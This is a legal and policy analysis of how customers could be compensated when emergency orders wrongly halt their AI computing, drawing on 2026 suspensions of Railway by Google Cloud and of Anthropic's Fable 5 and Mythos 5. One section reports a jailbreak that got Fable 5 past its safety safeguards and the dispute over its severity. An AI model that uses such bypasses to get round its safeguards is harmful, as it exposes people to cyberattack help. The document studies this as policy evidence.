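# Compensating customers whose AI computing is wrongly suspended in an emergency

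## Mistaken halt orders and three ways to pay for them

Many companies that train or run artificial intelligence rent their computers from a compute provider. The provider can cut a customer off, and in an emergency a government may order it to. Sometimes the danger will turn out not to have existed, and the customer will have lost money for nothing. A legislature can leave the customer with the loss or make someone else pay. No known statute entitles customers of AI computing to payment after such a mistake. Other fields of law offer three models: compensation from the government, a bond from whoever asked for the halt, and damages from anyone who knowingly gave a false warning.

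### Who decides, who acts and who loses

Suppose a security firm watches network traffic for signs of AI systems running out of control. One Friday night it sees an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, copying large files to a dozen unfamiliar servers. The agent belongs to a small company that sorts X-rays for hospitals, and it runs in a rented data center. The firm phones a government agency, which orders the data center's owner to stop the workload. The owner stops it within the hour. On Monday engineers find that the agent was making backups, as the company had instructed.

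The security firm is the requester, the party whose report leads to the halt. The agency decides, and its binding instruction is a halt order. If the security firm had gone straight to the data center's owner, its message would have been a halt request, which the owner could refuse. The owner is the compute provider, which carries out the halt. The X-ray company is the suspended customer. It loses a weekend's fees, pays to restart its system and may lose a hospital contract. The hospitals are downstream users. They also suffer losses, though they have no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it. A halt can affect many downstream users. According to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, around half of National Health Service trusts in England have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays, and 86% of UK financial firms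 report using AI, some of it to detect fraud.

The example is invented, but most of the parties in it had real counterparts in 2026. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) described a warning from Amazon's chief executive that preceded a government order against two models of the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) covered a complaint by Railway, a hosting company, that its compute provider had suspended it in error.

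*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues for an emergency shutdown capacity. An AI system is relatively easy to stop while it sits in data centers and much harder to stop once it has spread to personal computers, which is a reason to act early. But acting early means acting on thin evidence, so some halts will be mistakes even if everyone does their job well. Compute providers are an obvious choice to carry out halts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that they can deny a customer access directly, restrict a suspicious workload while they investigate, and act on intelligence from law enforcement.

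The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found none in force that covers this layer of infrastructure. Perez proposes emergency legislation that would let an agency order compute providers, among others, to interrupt specified activity to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire unless renewed and set conditions for resuming. Affected parties would get prompt review, but the safeguards do not include compensation.

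The number of parties harmed depends on where the halt is applied. Perez distinguishes six sites where someone can stop a running agent, including the server that runs the agent's program and the separate servers that run the AI model behind it. In the X-ray example, shutting down the program's server harms one company and its hospitals. Shutting down the model's servers would also cut off every other user of that model, though they did nothing to attract attention.

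### Four meanings of "wrongful"

A customer who calls a halt wrongful may be making any of four complaints, and each needs different proof.

The simplest kind of mistaken halt is one ordered in response to a danger that later evidence, usually from logs and engineers, shows did not exist. The halt counts as mistaken even if everyone acted in good faith.

A customer may instead complain that the decision was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time, in which case later findings don't count. Perez recounts how the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, within days of a second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The danger was real. But if the two crashes had turned out to have unrelated causes that posed no further danger, the grounding would have been unnecessary but still reasonable on March 13.

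Another complaint is that the order was unlawful, because the agency had no power to make it, skipped a required step or went further than its statute allows. A court can rule on this without determining whether the danger was real.

Finally, the notice may have been knowingly false, meaning that the requester knew a material statement in it was untrue. Most of the evidence of that knowledge is in the requester's own files.

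The Friday-night halt was wrongful only because the danger did not exist. The agency had alarming traffic data and, we assume, a statute that allowed the order, and the security firm believed its own report. If the firm had instead recognized that the traffic was only backups, and phoned anyway because it sells a competing X-ray service, its notice would have been knowingly false. The agency's decision might still be reasonable and lawful, because the agency knew only what the firm had told it.

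The opposite pattern occurred after the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, when the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The hazard was real, but a federal district court blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf and two drillers later went bankrupt.

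*Hornbeck* also raises a question underlying the first complaint, namely who must have posed the danger. An agency that halts every customer running a certain AI model may be right about one of them and wrong about the rest. If a compensation statute pays when "there was no danger," the rest would have to argue that the phrase covers danger that existed, but not in their own workloads. They could easily be the largest group of claimants. The drafters would have to settle in advance whether these customers qualify.

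### How a shield for the provider leaves the customer without a claim

A provider that halts a customer's computing on an agency's order may be sued for breach of contract if the alarm is false, but people may get hurt if the provider refuses and the alarm is true. A legislature that wants providers to comply quickly may therefore shield them from claims over halts they carried out in good faith.

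American copyright law has worked this way since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 512 protects websites that host users' material from liability for the users' infringements. A host that receives a copyright owner's notice must remove the material to keep that protection, as the Department of Justice (2017) explained in a brief to the Supreme Court in *Lenz v. Universal*. Section 512(g) also shields the host from the user's claim over a removal made in good faith, if the host follows set steps for notifying the user and restoring the material. The user can send a counter-notice, and the material generally returns in about fourteen days, according to the law firm Vondran Legal. That delay is acceptable for a home video but too long for a hospital's X-ray service.

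Loren (2011) observed that this gives hosts good reason to comply automatically with any notice they receive, and that copyright owners can abuse that compliance to silence critics or to claim more than the law gives them. A host takes a risk if it refuses but loses very little if it complies, since the loss then falls on the user.

If the same liability shield covered a compute provider, the X-ray company could not sue the provider. It could sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has consented to such suits, and it would have little basis for a claim if the order was lawful and reasonable when made. The security firm owed it nothing under any contract and gave an honest warning, which most legislators would want to encourage. The company would have no one to claim from, even though everyone behaved properly. The leading bill in Congress, the House of Representatives'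 *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would not change this. It would let the firm that receives a shutdown order seek review, but that firm's users would only be notified.

Removing the provider's shield would compensate customers less than they might expect. *TokenBank* (2026), a study of financial protection for buyers of AI services, gives the example of Amazon Bedrock, through which customers rent AI models. Amazon's service agreement bases outage credits on the customer's service charges, not on the business losses that follow. These consequential losses, such as missed sales and restart costs, would probably be many times the X-ray company's computing bill for the weekend. Removing the shield would also bring back the hesitation it was meant to prevent. So there is a case for keeping the provider protected and finding someone else to compensate customers.

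### The three designs

A **government indemnity** is a payment that a statute sets for a loss caused by a lawful government measure. The agency that ordered the halt, or a public fund, pays the suspended customer if the danger is later found not to have existed, and the customer need not prove fault. The statute lists which losses count, and the legislature must choose whether to include consequential losses. Of the three designs, this one best fits the honest Friday-night mistake. *TokenBank* observes that private compensation funds receive many claims at once when services fail together, so a fund that copes with ordinary failures may run out of money in a large one. A government indemnity could face the same problem, because one order can stop hundreds of customers. An agency that pays from its own budget might also hesitate to give an order it ought to give.

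Under a **security bond**, the requester lodges money or a guarantee, and the customer recovers its proven losses from it, up to the sum lodged, if a court or tribunal finds the halt wrongful. The model is Rule 65(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose text appears in the University of Iowa's *Provisional and Final Remedies*. A court may issue a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains someone before trial, only if the applicant gives security in an amount the court considers proper to cover the costs and damages of a party wrongfully restrained. Payment isn't automatic if the applicant's case later fails. In *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the court must first determine that the restraint was wrongful. The rule exempts the United States and its agencies from giving security, so copying it unchanged for AI emergencies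 would produce no fund when a federal agency requests the halt. A private firm that must find a large sum at short notice may also decide not to request a halt.

**Damages for a knowingly false notice.** The sender of the notice pays only if they knew that a material statement in it was untrue. This follows section 512(f) of the copyright statute, under which anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages, including legal costs. The alleged infringer, copyright owners and their licensees, and the service provider can all claim, but the section does not list downstream users. It also applies to anyone who knowingly misstates that material was removed by mistake, so an AI version could make a customer liable for lying to get a dangerous workload restarted. Customers harmed by an honest mistake would receive no compensation under this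 design.

Carelessness falls between an honest mistake and a lie. London's railway byelaws, which Perez cites in a history of emergency stops, make it an offense to activate an alarm "without reasonable cause," so a passenger can commit the offense through carelessness. The penalty is a fine, which does not compensate the people on the delayed train. A legislature could combine this lower threshold with a payment to the suspended customer, but that would make cautious requesters more nervous.

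The third design can also cause confusion about the term "statutory damages." In American law, the term usually means a sum or range that the legislature fixes in advance and that a claimant can collect without proving a loss. Section 512(f) does not provide statutory damages in this sense, although it is a statute that awards damages. A user who sues under it over a false notice must prove the losses the removal caused. By contrast, section 504 of the same statute, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, lets a copyright owner whose work has been infringed choose between actual damages plus the infringer's profits and statutory damages, which ordinarily run from $750 to $30,000 for each work.

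The choice between proven damages and a fixed sum could decide whether a suspended customer's claim is worth bringing. Proven damages depend on the size of the loss, but a young company with few past sales will struggle to show what it would have earned over a lost weekend. A fixed sum is quick and cheap to award, but it would overpay a customer whose idle test run stopped for an hour and underpay the X-ray company. Either measure could go with any of the three designs, and a drafter who copied section 512(f) would get proven damages.

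### What the evidence can show about an untried scheme

No legislature has tried any of these designs on AI computing, so the evidence has to come from related cases. The suspensions of 2026 can show what kinds of loss customers suffer and how quickly service returns, but they are too few to estimate a rate of mistaken halts. Current law and pending bills show who would have a claim after a halt, though the bills could change before a vote.

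Older compensation statutes are useful drafting examples because they show how legislators defined the mistake and which losses they covered or left out. To learn whether the money arrived, one needs payment records showing amounts, delays and refusals. Those records come from industries whose losses may be easier to price than an interrupted AI workload.

Court decisions on security bonds can show how judges set the sum and when they release it. But those judges had an applicant before them and some time to think, and an agency facing a runaway AI system may have neither. Cases on false copyright notices are good evidence of how hard it is to prove what a sender knew. Counts of faulty notices are less useful here, because senders can produce copyright notices in bulk at almost no cost, while a call to a national security agency about a dangerous AI system is rarer and more serious. Economic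 theory can indicate the direction in which each payment rule would change the behavior of requesters, agencies and customers, but the size of the change depends on numbers that nobody has yet collected for AI halts.

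## What two suspensions in 2026 did to customers

On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud cut off the hosting company Railway, apparently by mistake. The case shows what happens when a compute provider stops a customer's machines. On June 12, the US Department of Commerce issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer. In that case, a government acted within a day on a disputed warning. Neither event exactly matches a halt order against rented AI computing, because Google acted without any government instruction or emergency, and the Commerce Department's order stopped access to AI models while the computers that customers rented kept running.

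### A short suspension and a long outage

Railway runs other companies' software on its own machines and on others it rents from Google and Amazon. Its more than three million users host around ten million services, databases and programming interfaces there, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Google was the compute provider, Railway was the suspended customer, and Railway's users were downstream.

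*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the outage from Railway's side. It lasted about eight hours. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and at 22:19 staff found that Google had suspended the company's main account. They filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and regained access to the account at 22:29. The report dates the suspension to 22:20, but its log shows that staff had already found it a minute earlier. Railway was probably locked out from about 22:10, when the failures were detected, which would make the lockout about nineteen minutes long.

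After the account was reopened, every rented machine was still off, and Railway could not reach the disks holding its data. The disks came back between 23:09 and 23:54, but Google's network was still down, and the machines only began to recover at 01:30. Engineers then brought them up in batches and held back customers' queued software updates, because releasing everything at once could have overwhelmed the system. At 02:47 GitHub, a site where programmers store code, began limiting the high volume of requests from Railway, which kept some users from logging in. The main services were working by 04:00, and Railway's engineers moved to monitoring at 06:14.

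The outage also cut off Railway workloads that were not on Google Cloud. Those on Amazon's cloud or Railway's own hardware kept running, but visitors reach them through Railway's edge proxies, servers that use a routing table to find the machine hosting each service. The proxies refreshed that table from a system on Google Cloud. They could use saved copies until those began to expire at 22:35, and after that they could no longer find the workloads. At the worst point, nobody could reach any Railway workload in any region, including those that were still running.

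A compensation statute would have to deal with both problems. If it paid only for the time a suspension was in force, Railway could claim for only nineteen minutes of an eight-hour outage. Drafters could instead count the time until a competent customer could reasonably have restored service. The spread to other clouds is harder to deal with, because Railway's own design turned a partial failure into a total one. Khanduri and De Arkland accepted responsibility for that design and said Railway would remove the dependency. Whoever had to pay would argue that Railway should bear the losses a better design would have prevented. That argument is fair against a large hosting company, but less fair against a small customer that cannot afford a spare copy of its systems on a second cloud.

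According to Khanduri and De Arkland, Google's action was automated, affected many accounts and came without warning. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had issued no public statement explaining it. TechRadar reported that the suspension followed suspicious activity, so the evidence that it was a mistake is mainly Railway's own claim, though the quick return of the account supports it. Sharwood's *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (2026) reported Railway's complaint that it was treated this way after spending more than $10 million. Neither company is known to have announced a payment from Google. In 2024, by contrast, Google Cloud's chief executive publicly took the blame after Google deleted an Australian investment fund's systems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Such an admission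 doesn't compensate anyone, but it would spare a claimant from having to prove the mistake.

### How the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations. Fable 5, which went on general sale, is the same model with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets past its safeguards.

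*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected the government to respond as it did.

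At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening or the next morning to raise the alarm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon may not have volunteered its information. Fortune (2026) cited an unnamed source in Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If the law had required the requester to post a security bond, someone would have had to decide which of at least six companies should post it, and whether a company that answers a government's question counts as a requester.

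Before acting, White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it was possible to strip away Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). An unnamed source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

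The models were still available when a letter from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed the government's approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. A breach could bring criminal and civil penalties.

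The letter's wording allowed US citizens to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone at about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed US official, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realized the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. A statute that paid only for losses an order required might exclude every American customer, because the letter did not mention them. Lutnick's reply would support their claims, but they would first have to prove that he made it.

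Customers got the models back at different times. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, about eighteen days after it went offline. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. It was still negotiating access for its remaining Mythos partners.

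### Refunds and extra days

Anthropic's announcements of the shutdown and the return do not mention refunds. The terms come from less established press outlets. Customers who had upgraded after June 9 could get a prorated refund if they canceled before June 20, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) attributed similar terms to Forbes but could not confirm them on an Anthropic page. According to ifeng's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), people who had subscribed through Apple's App Store had to request refunds from Apple, and many who had paid $220 could get only half of it back.

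To get a refund, a customer had to cancel the whole subscription and lose access to Anthropic's older models, which still worked. The refund deadline fell eleven days before Fable 5 returned, and at that point nobody outside the talks could know how long the suspension would last.

Subscribers who stayed got some of the lost time back. Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans through June 22, TechTimes reported. When the model returned, Anthropic included it only through July 7, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted the shortfall. Anthropic then extended the offer to July 12, according to Android Authority (2026). Counting the four days before the shutdown, paid plans included the model for sixteen calendar days, compared with the fourteen first promised.

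None of these offers covered consequential losses, such as the customers a company lost because its own product ran on Fable 5.

### Why it is hard to say whether the order was wrongful

The government's case was that Anthropic had a serious problem and would not deal with it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused their request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks also argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness," and other sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first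 test of a new executive order on AI. An official told Axios that the government had left other developers alone because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

Anthropic argued that there had been very little to fix. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case, but said every model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders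 normally ask. More than a hundred security and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Suppose a statute compensated suspended customers if the danger had not existed. The jailbreak did exist, and Anthropic's test results matched Amazon's report of what the model did, but how much it mattered is disputed. If anyone could get the same help from other models, withdrawing Fable 5 may have made nobody safer. But the NSA may have feared that the same weakness would open up the rest of Mythos's abilities, and its analysis is not public. The statute would have to specify whether a tribunal should compare the danger from the halted model with having no such model, or with the danger from models already on sale.

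Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. This repair doesn't settle the matter, because it could be an admission that the problem needed fixing or just something Anthropic had to do to get the models back. A US official told Axios that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the government wanted even stronger safeguards.

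A customer who argued instead that the decision was unreasonable at the time could point to the 90-minute deadline and other models' similar abilities. The government could answer that it had consulted the NSA and had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. It may also have had another reason. Tom's Hardware relayed a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. A tribunal that could not see the government's files would judge the decision on only some of the reasons for it.

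It is also hard to tell whether the order was lawful, because the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, export-control experts also pointed out that people use these models remotely and that the rules do not control remote access. The dispute ended in negotiation, which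 left the legal question open.

The complaint that the notice was knowingly false looks the weakest. Amazon's researchers reported behavior that Anthropic later reproduced, so the behavior was not invented, even if someone exaggerated its importance.

### What customers lost and how they could prove it

Neither Railway nor Anthropic put a figure on its customers' losses in its account, so the two cases show the kinds of loss but not their size. They are also a poor guide to how long a typical halt would last, since one outage lasted eight hours and the other about eighteen days. Both made the news because they affected so many people, while a mistaken halt of one small company's workload might never be reported.

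| Type of loss | Example from 2026 | Main proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid for nothing | Subscriptions bought to use Fable 5 | Invoices, and logs of when access ended and returned |
| Work since the last saved state | None documented | Job logs and the hourly price of the machines |
| Restart costs | Railway's overnight recovery | Incident records, staff hours and new suppliers' invoices |
| Lost sales | Likely among Railway's users, but with no published figures | Earlier sales and failed requests, plus an estimate |
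| Claims by downstream users | Possible claims against Railway | Contracts, written claims and proof of payment |

**Fees** are the easiest loss to prove. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The script received its last answer at 6:57:59 p.m. Pacific time on June 12 and an error at 6:59:00. The error included a request number that Anthropic could presumably match to its own records. A log like this shows when the loss began to within about a minute, and an invoice shows the price. The error message also recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. Whoever pays the compensation could argue that customers should have switched to Opus 4.8 and would then have lost only the difference in value between the two models.

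**Lost work** matters most to a customer who is training a model. Long training jobs save their progress at intervals, and an abrupt stop destroys the work done since the last save. The basic loss is the machine-hours used since that save multiplied by the hourly price, and a customer can prove both from logs and invoices. Neither case provides an example of this loss. Railway recovered its disks, and the only records that Khanduri and De Arkland describe as reset are those of users accepting its terms of service. Fable 5's customers were paying for a model's answers, so they had no training jobs on Anthropic's machines.

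A short warning could prevent much of this loss by giving customers time to save their work. Railway had no warning, but Fable 5's customers had some. Willison was quoting Anthropic's announcement, and still using the model, almost an hour before access ended. A halt order could allow a few minutes for saving, unless the danger was too urgent for even that delay.

**Restart costs** are also documented, but the payer can dispute whether they were necessary. InfoQ reported that one Railway customer told other programmers it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The new supplier's invoice would prove the expense. The payer could reply that Railway's service returned within eight hours, though the customer could not have known that when it decided to move. Railway also plans to depend less on Google, but it would be hard to charge all of that work to the suspension, because it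 will leave the company with a better network than before.

**Lost sales** depend on what would have happened without the halt. Logs can show how many visitors a website turned away, but not how many would have bought something or came back the next day. A shop with years of sales can compare the night of the halt with similar nights, but a product built on Fable 5 had at most four days of sales to compare with.

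Some losses may never show up in a company's accounts. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in software, and that the restriction left them with less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. If a hacker later broke in through a flaw that Mythos might have found, the company would struggle to prove that the suspension caused the breach.

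**Claims by downstream users** are easier to value once someone has paid them. Railway could show its contract with a user, the user's complaint and the bank transfer. What it owed would depend partly on that contract's liability limits. A statute would also need to prevent double payment. If Railway compensated a user for a night's lost sales and then claimed that sum from a public fund, the user should not be able to claim for the same loss. Railway's platform has around ten million services, so checking for overlapping claims could take far longer than the outage lasted.

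## What suspended customers can recover under present law and pending bills

A suspended customer can seek compensation today through its contract with the compute provider, an insurance policy, a negligence suit against the government, or the constitutional right to payment when the government takes property. In most cases these will cover little or none of the loss. The bills that lawmakers in Washington and London considered in 2026 would do little to change this, although one British amendment would allow compensation in limited cases.

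### Contracts that allow the halt

Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud publish standard terms for customers who have not negotiated their own. Amazon's 2025 customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately upon notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers' systems or could expose someone to legal liability. A warning from a security firm could satisfy all three conditions. Amazon can also end the agreement to comply with a government body's request, even if the request is not a binding order. Google's terms let it suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes it must do so to protect its infrastructure or other customers, or to comply with the law.

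A provider that suspends on one of these grounds hasn't broken the contract, so the customer has no claim. The customer may also owe money, because Amazon keeps charging for whatever the account still uses, such as stored data.

Service credits, the discounts that providers give after an outage, don't help much either. Suppose the X-ray company's machines are off for 60 hours of a 30-day month, so they run 91.7% of the time. If Amazon's equipment had failed, its service-level agreement for rented machines would credit the company with all of that month's charges for them, because availability fell below 95%. But the agreement excludes downtime that results from a suspension or from events outside Amazon's reasonable control, so the company would get no credit after a halt order.

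A customer is in a stronger position if the provider had no ground for the suspension, as Railway says of Google. Such a suspension may breach the contract. But Google's and Amazon's standard terms exclude lost revenue and profits, and they cap most other claims at roughly the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The cap could be millions of dollars for a customer of Railway's size, but the exclusion would hurt it more because much of a hosting company's loss in an outage is lost revenue. Some courts set such limits aside when a provider was grossly negligent or acted deliberately, but a false alarm from an automated system would rarely qualify. Amazon's terms also excuse failures that result from government orders.

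A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing can bargain for advance warning or a higher cap, but the X-ray company has to take the standard terms.

### Insurance against government orders

American property policies often include "civil authority" coverage, which replaces income lost when an official order closes off a business's premises. Under the insurance industry's standard form, this coverage applies only if the order follows damage to other property within a mile, and it begins 72 hours after the order. A mistaken halt damages no building, and the Friday-night halt ended before the 72 hours were up.

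During the pandemic, thousands of American businesses claimed under this coverage for income they lost to closure orders. Most courts that ruled on the question sided with the insurers, holding that a closure order is not physical loss or damage. Insurers would raise the same objection to a claim from a customer whose rented machines were switched off but intact.

Many cyber insurance policies cover income lost when a supplier's computers fail. But policies commonly exclude losses from government seizures and shutdown orders, and an insurer could argue that a computer switched off on purpose has not failed. Wording varies, so a customer would need to check its own policy. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the customer's right to recover from whoever is responsible. A compensation statute would therefore have to settle whether insurers can claim from any compensation fund. Otherwise,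 the public may end up reimbursing insurers for a risk they had collected premiums to cover.

### Why a negligence suit against the government usually fails

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 waived much of the government's sovereign immunity, which protects it from damages suits. The act lets people seek damages for negligence by federal employees if a private person would be liable under the relevant state's law. The most important exception here bars claims based on discretionary functions, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused."

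Courts apply the exception using a two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). They first ask whether the employee had a choice or was following a rule that dictated what to do. If the employee had a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that involves weighing public policy. If it was, the government is immune even if the employee chose badly.

The closest case to a mistaken halt is *Seaside Farm v. United States* (2016), which arose from a food safety warning. In June 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while investigating a *Salmonella* outbreak, warned consumers against eating certain kinds of raw red tomatoes, first in two states and then nationwide. Tomato sales collapsed. Investigators later traced much of the outbreak to hot peppers from Mexico, and the FDA lifted the warning in July. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower, sued for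 about $15 million, the value it said its crop had lost. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case because no rule dictated when the FDA must warn or how broadly, and the agency had to weigh the growers' livelihoods against the chance that more people would fall ill.

The court also worried that in the next outbreak the FDA would face liability whatever it did, if growers could sue over a warning that was too broad and patients could sue over one that came too late. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a runaway AI system, where the agency might have minutes to decide. It is a good argument against letting juries second-guess the decision, but a weaker one against compensation, because a fund could pay customers without any finding of fault.

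An agency can still lose its protection if it skips a mandatory step. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, for example, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown. If the Secretary consulted neither, the discretionary-function exception would probably not cover the omission.

Even then, the X-ray company would face other obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims that arise from misrepresentation or interference with contract rights, and the government would argue that a halt order interferes with a contract. State law is another obstacle, because courts in most states generally do not award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage. The same rule would usually protect a careless security firm. A customer would also have to show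 that the missing consultation made a difference, which is hard if both officials would have agreed to the order.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets customers ask a court to set aside an unlawful order, but it does not allow money damages. If they won, the court's ruling would let the machines be turned back on, but the agency would most likely have allowed that already. Export-control orders like the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 are largely exempt from this review.

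### Whether a halt is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A claim under this clause looks more promising than a negligence suit, because the customer does not have to prove carelessness and the discretionary-function exception does not apply. However, the customer would have difficulty showing that the government took something.

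A customer's best argument is that reserving particular machines for a month gives it something close to a lease, and the government must pay when it takes over a lease. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had occupied part of a warehouse that the company rented, and the Supreme Court held that the tenant was entitled to compensation for the temporary loss of its space. A suspended customer also loses the whole use of its machines, and a lost weekend of computing can't be given back. The government can't say that it was only stopping a harmful activity, since the danger did not exist. The public benefited from the precaution, so on this view the public should pay for it instead of one company.

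This argument is strong as a matter of fairness, but several precedents weigh against a court accepting it.

In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a very good price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year, so the buyer got no steel. The Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had taken the steel and only ended the contract, writing that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." The X-ray company is in the buyer's position because the order goes to its compute provider, and the company loses out when the provider can no longer perform.

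The customer could reply that it had more than a contract for future delivery, because its programs and data were already on the machines. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) weakens that reply. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The companies owned the mines outright, and many of the mines stayed shut for more than two years. The Supreme Court still found no taking, because the government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the closure had the same effect on the owners as a temporary seizure. Given this decision, a court is unlikely to compensate a customer who only rents the machines and loses the use of them for a weekend.

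*Central Eureka* suggests that a customer could win by showing that officials took control of the machines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government's seizure of a coal mine to prevent a strike was a taking, even though the mine kept running. A case in which an agency copied a customer's AI model and ran it for its own research would be closer to *Pewee Coal*, while one in which it told the provider to turn the machines off would be closer to *Central Eureka*.

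Modern courts also consider how much an owner lost and what it could reasonably have expected. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking, because the owners would regain the use of their land. It compared the loss with the value of the whole property over time. A three-day suspension would take up less than 1% of a one-year reservation. A customer whose contract lets the provider suspend service for security reasons, or to comply with the law, can also hardly claim that it expected uninterrupted service.

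**If the halt destroys something**, such as an unsaved training run or a model that engineers wipe to stop it from spreading, the customer can claim a more permanent loss. The government would then rely on *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals so that the Japanese could not use them. The government later paid for fuel and vehicles that the Army used or destroyed, but the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals, because officials may destroy property in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

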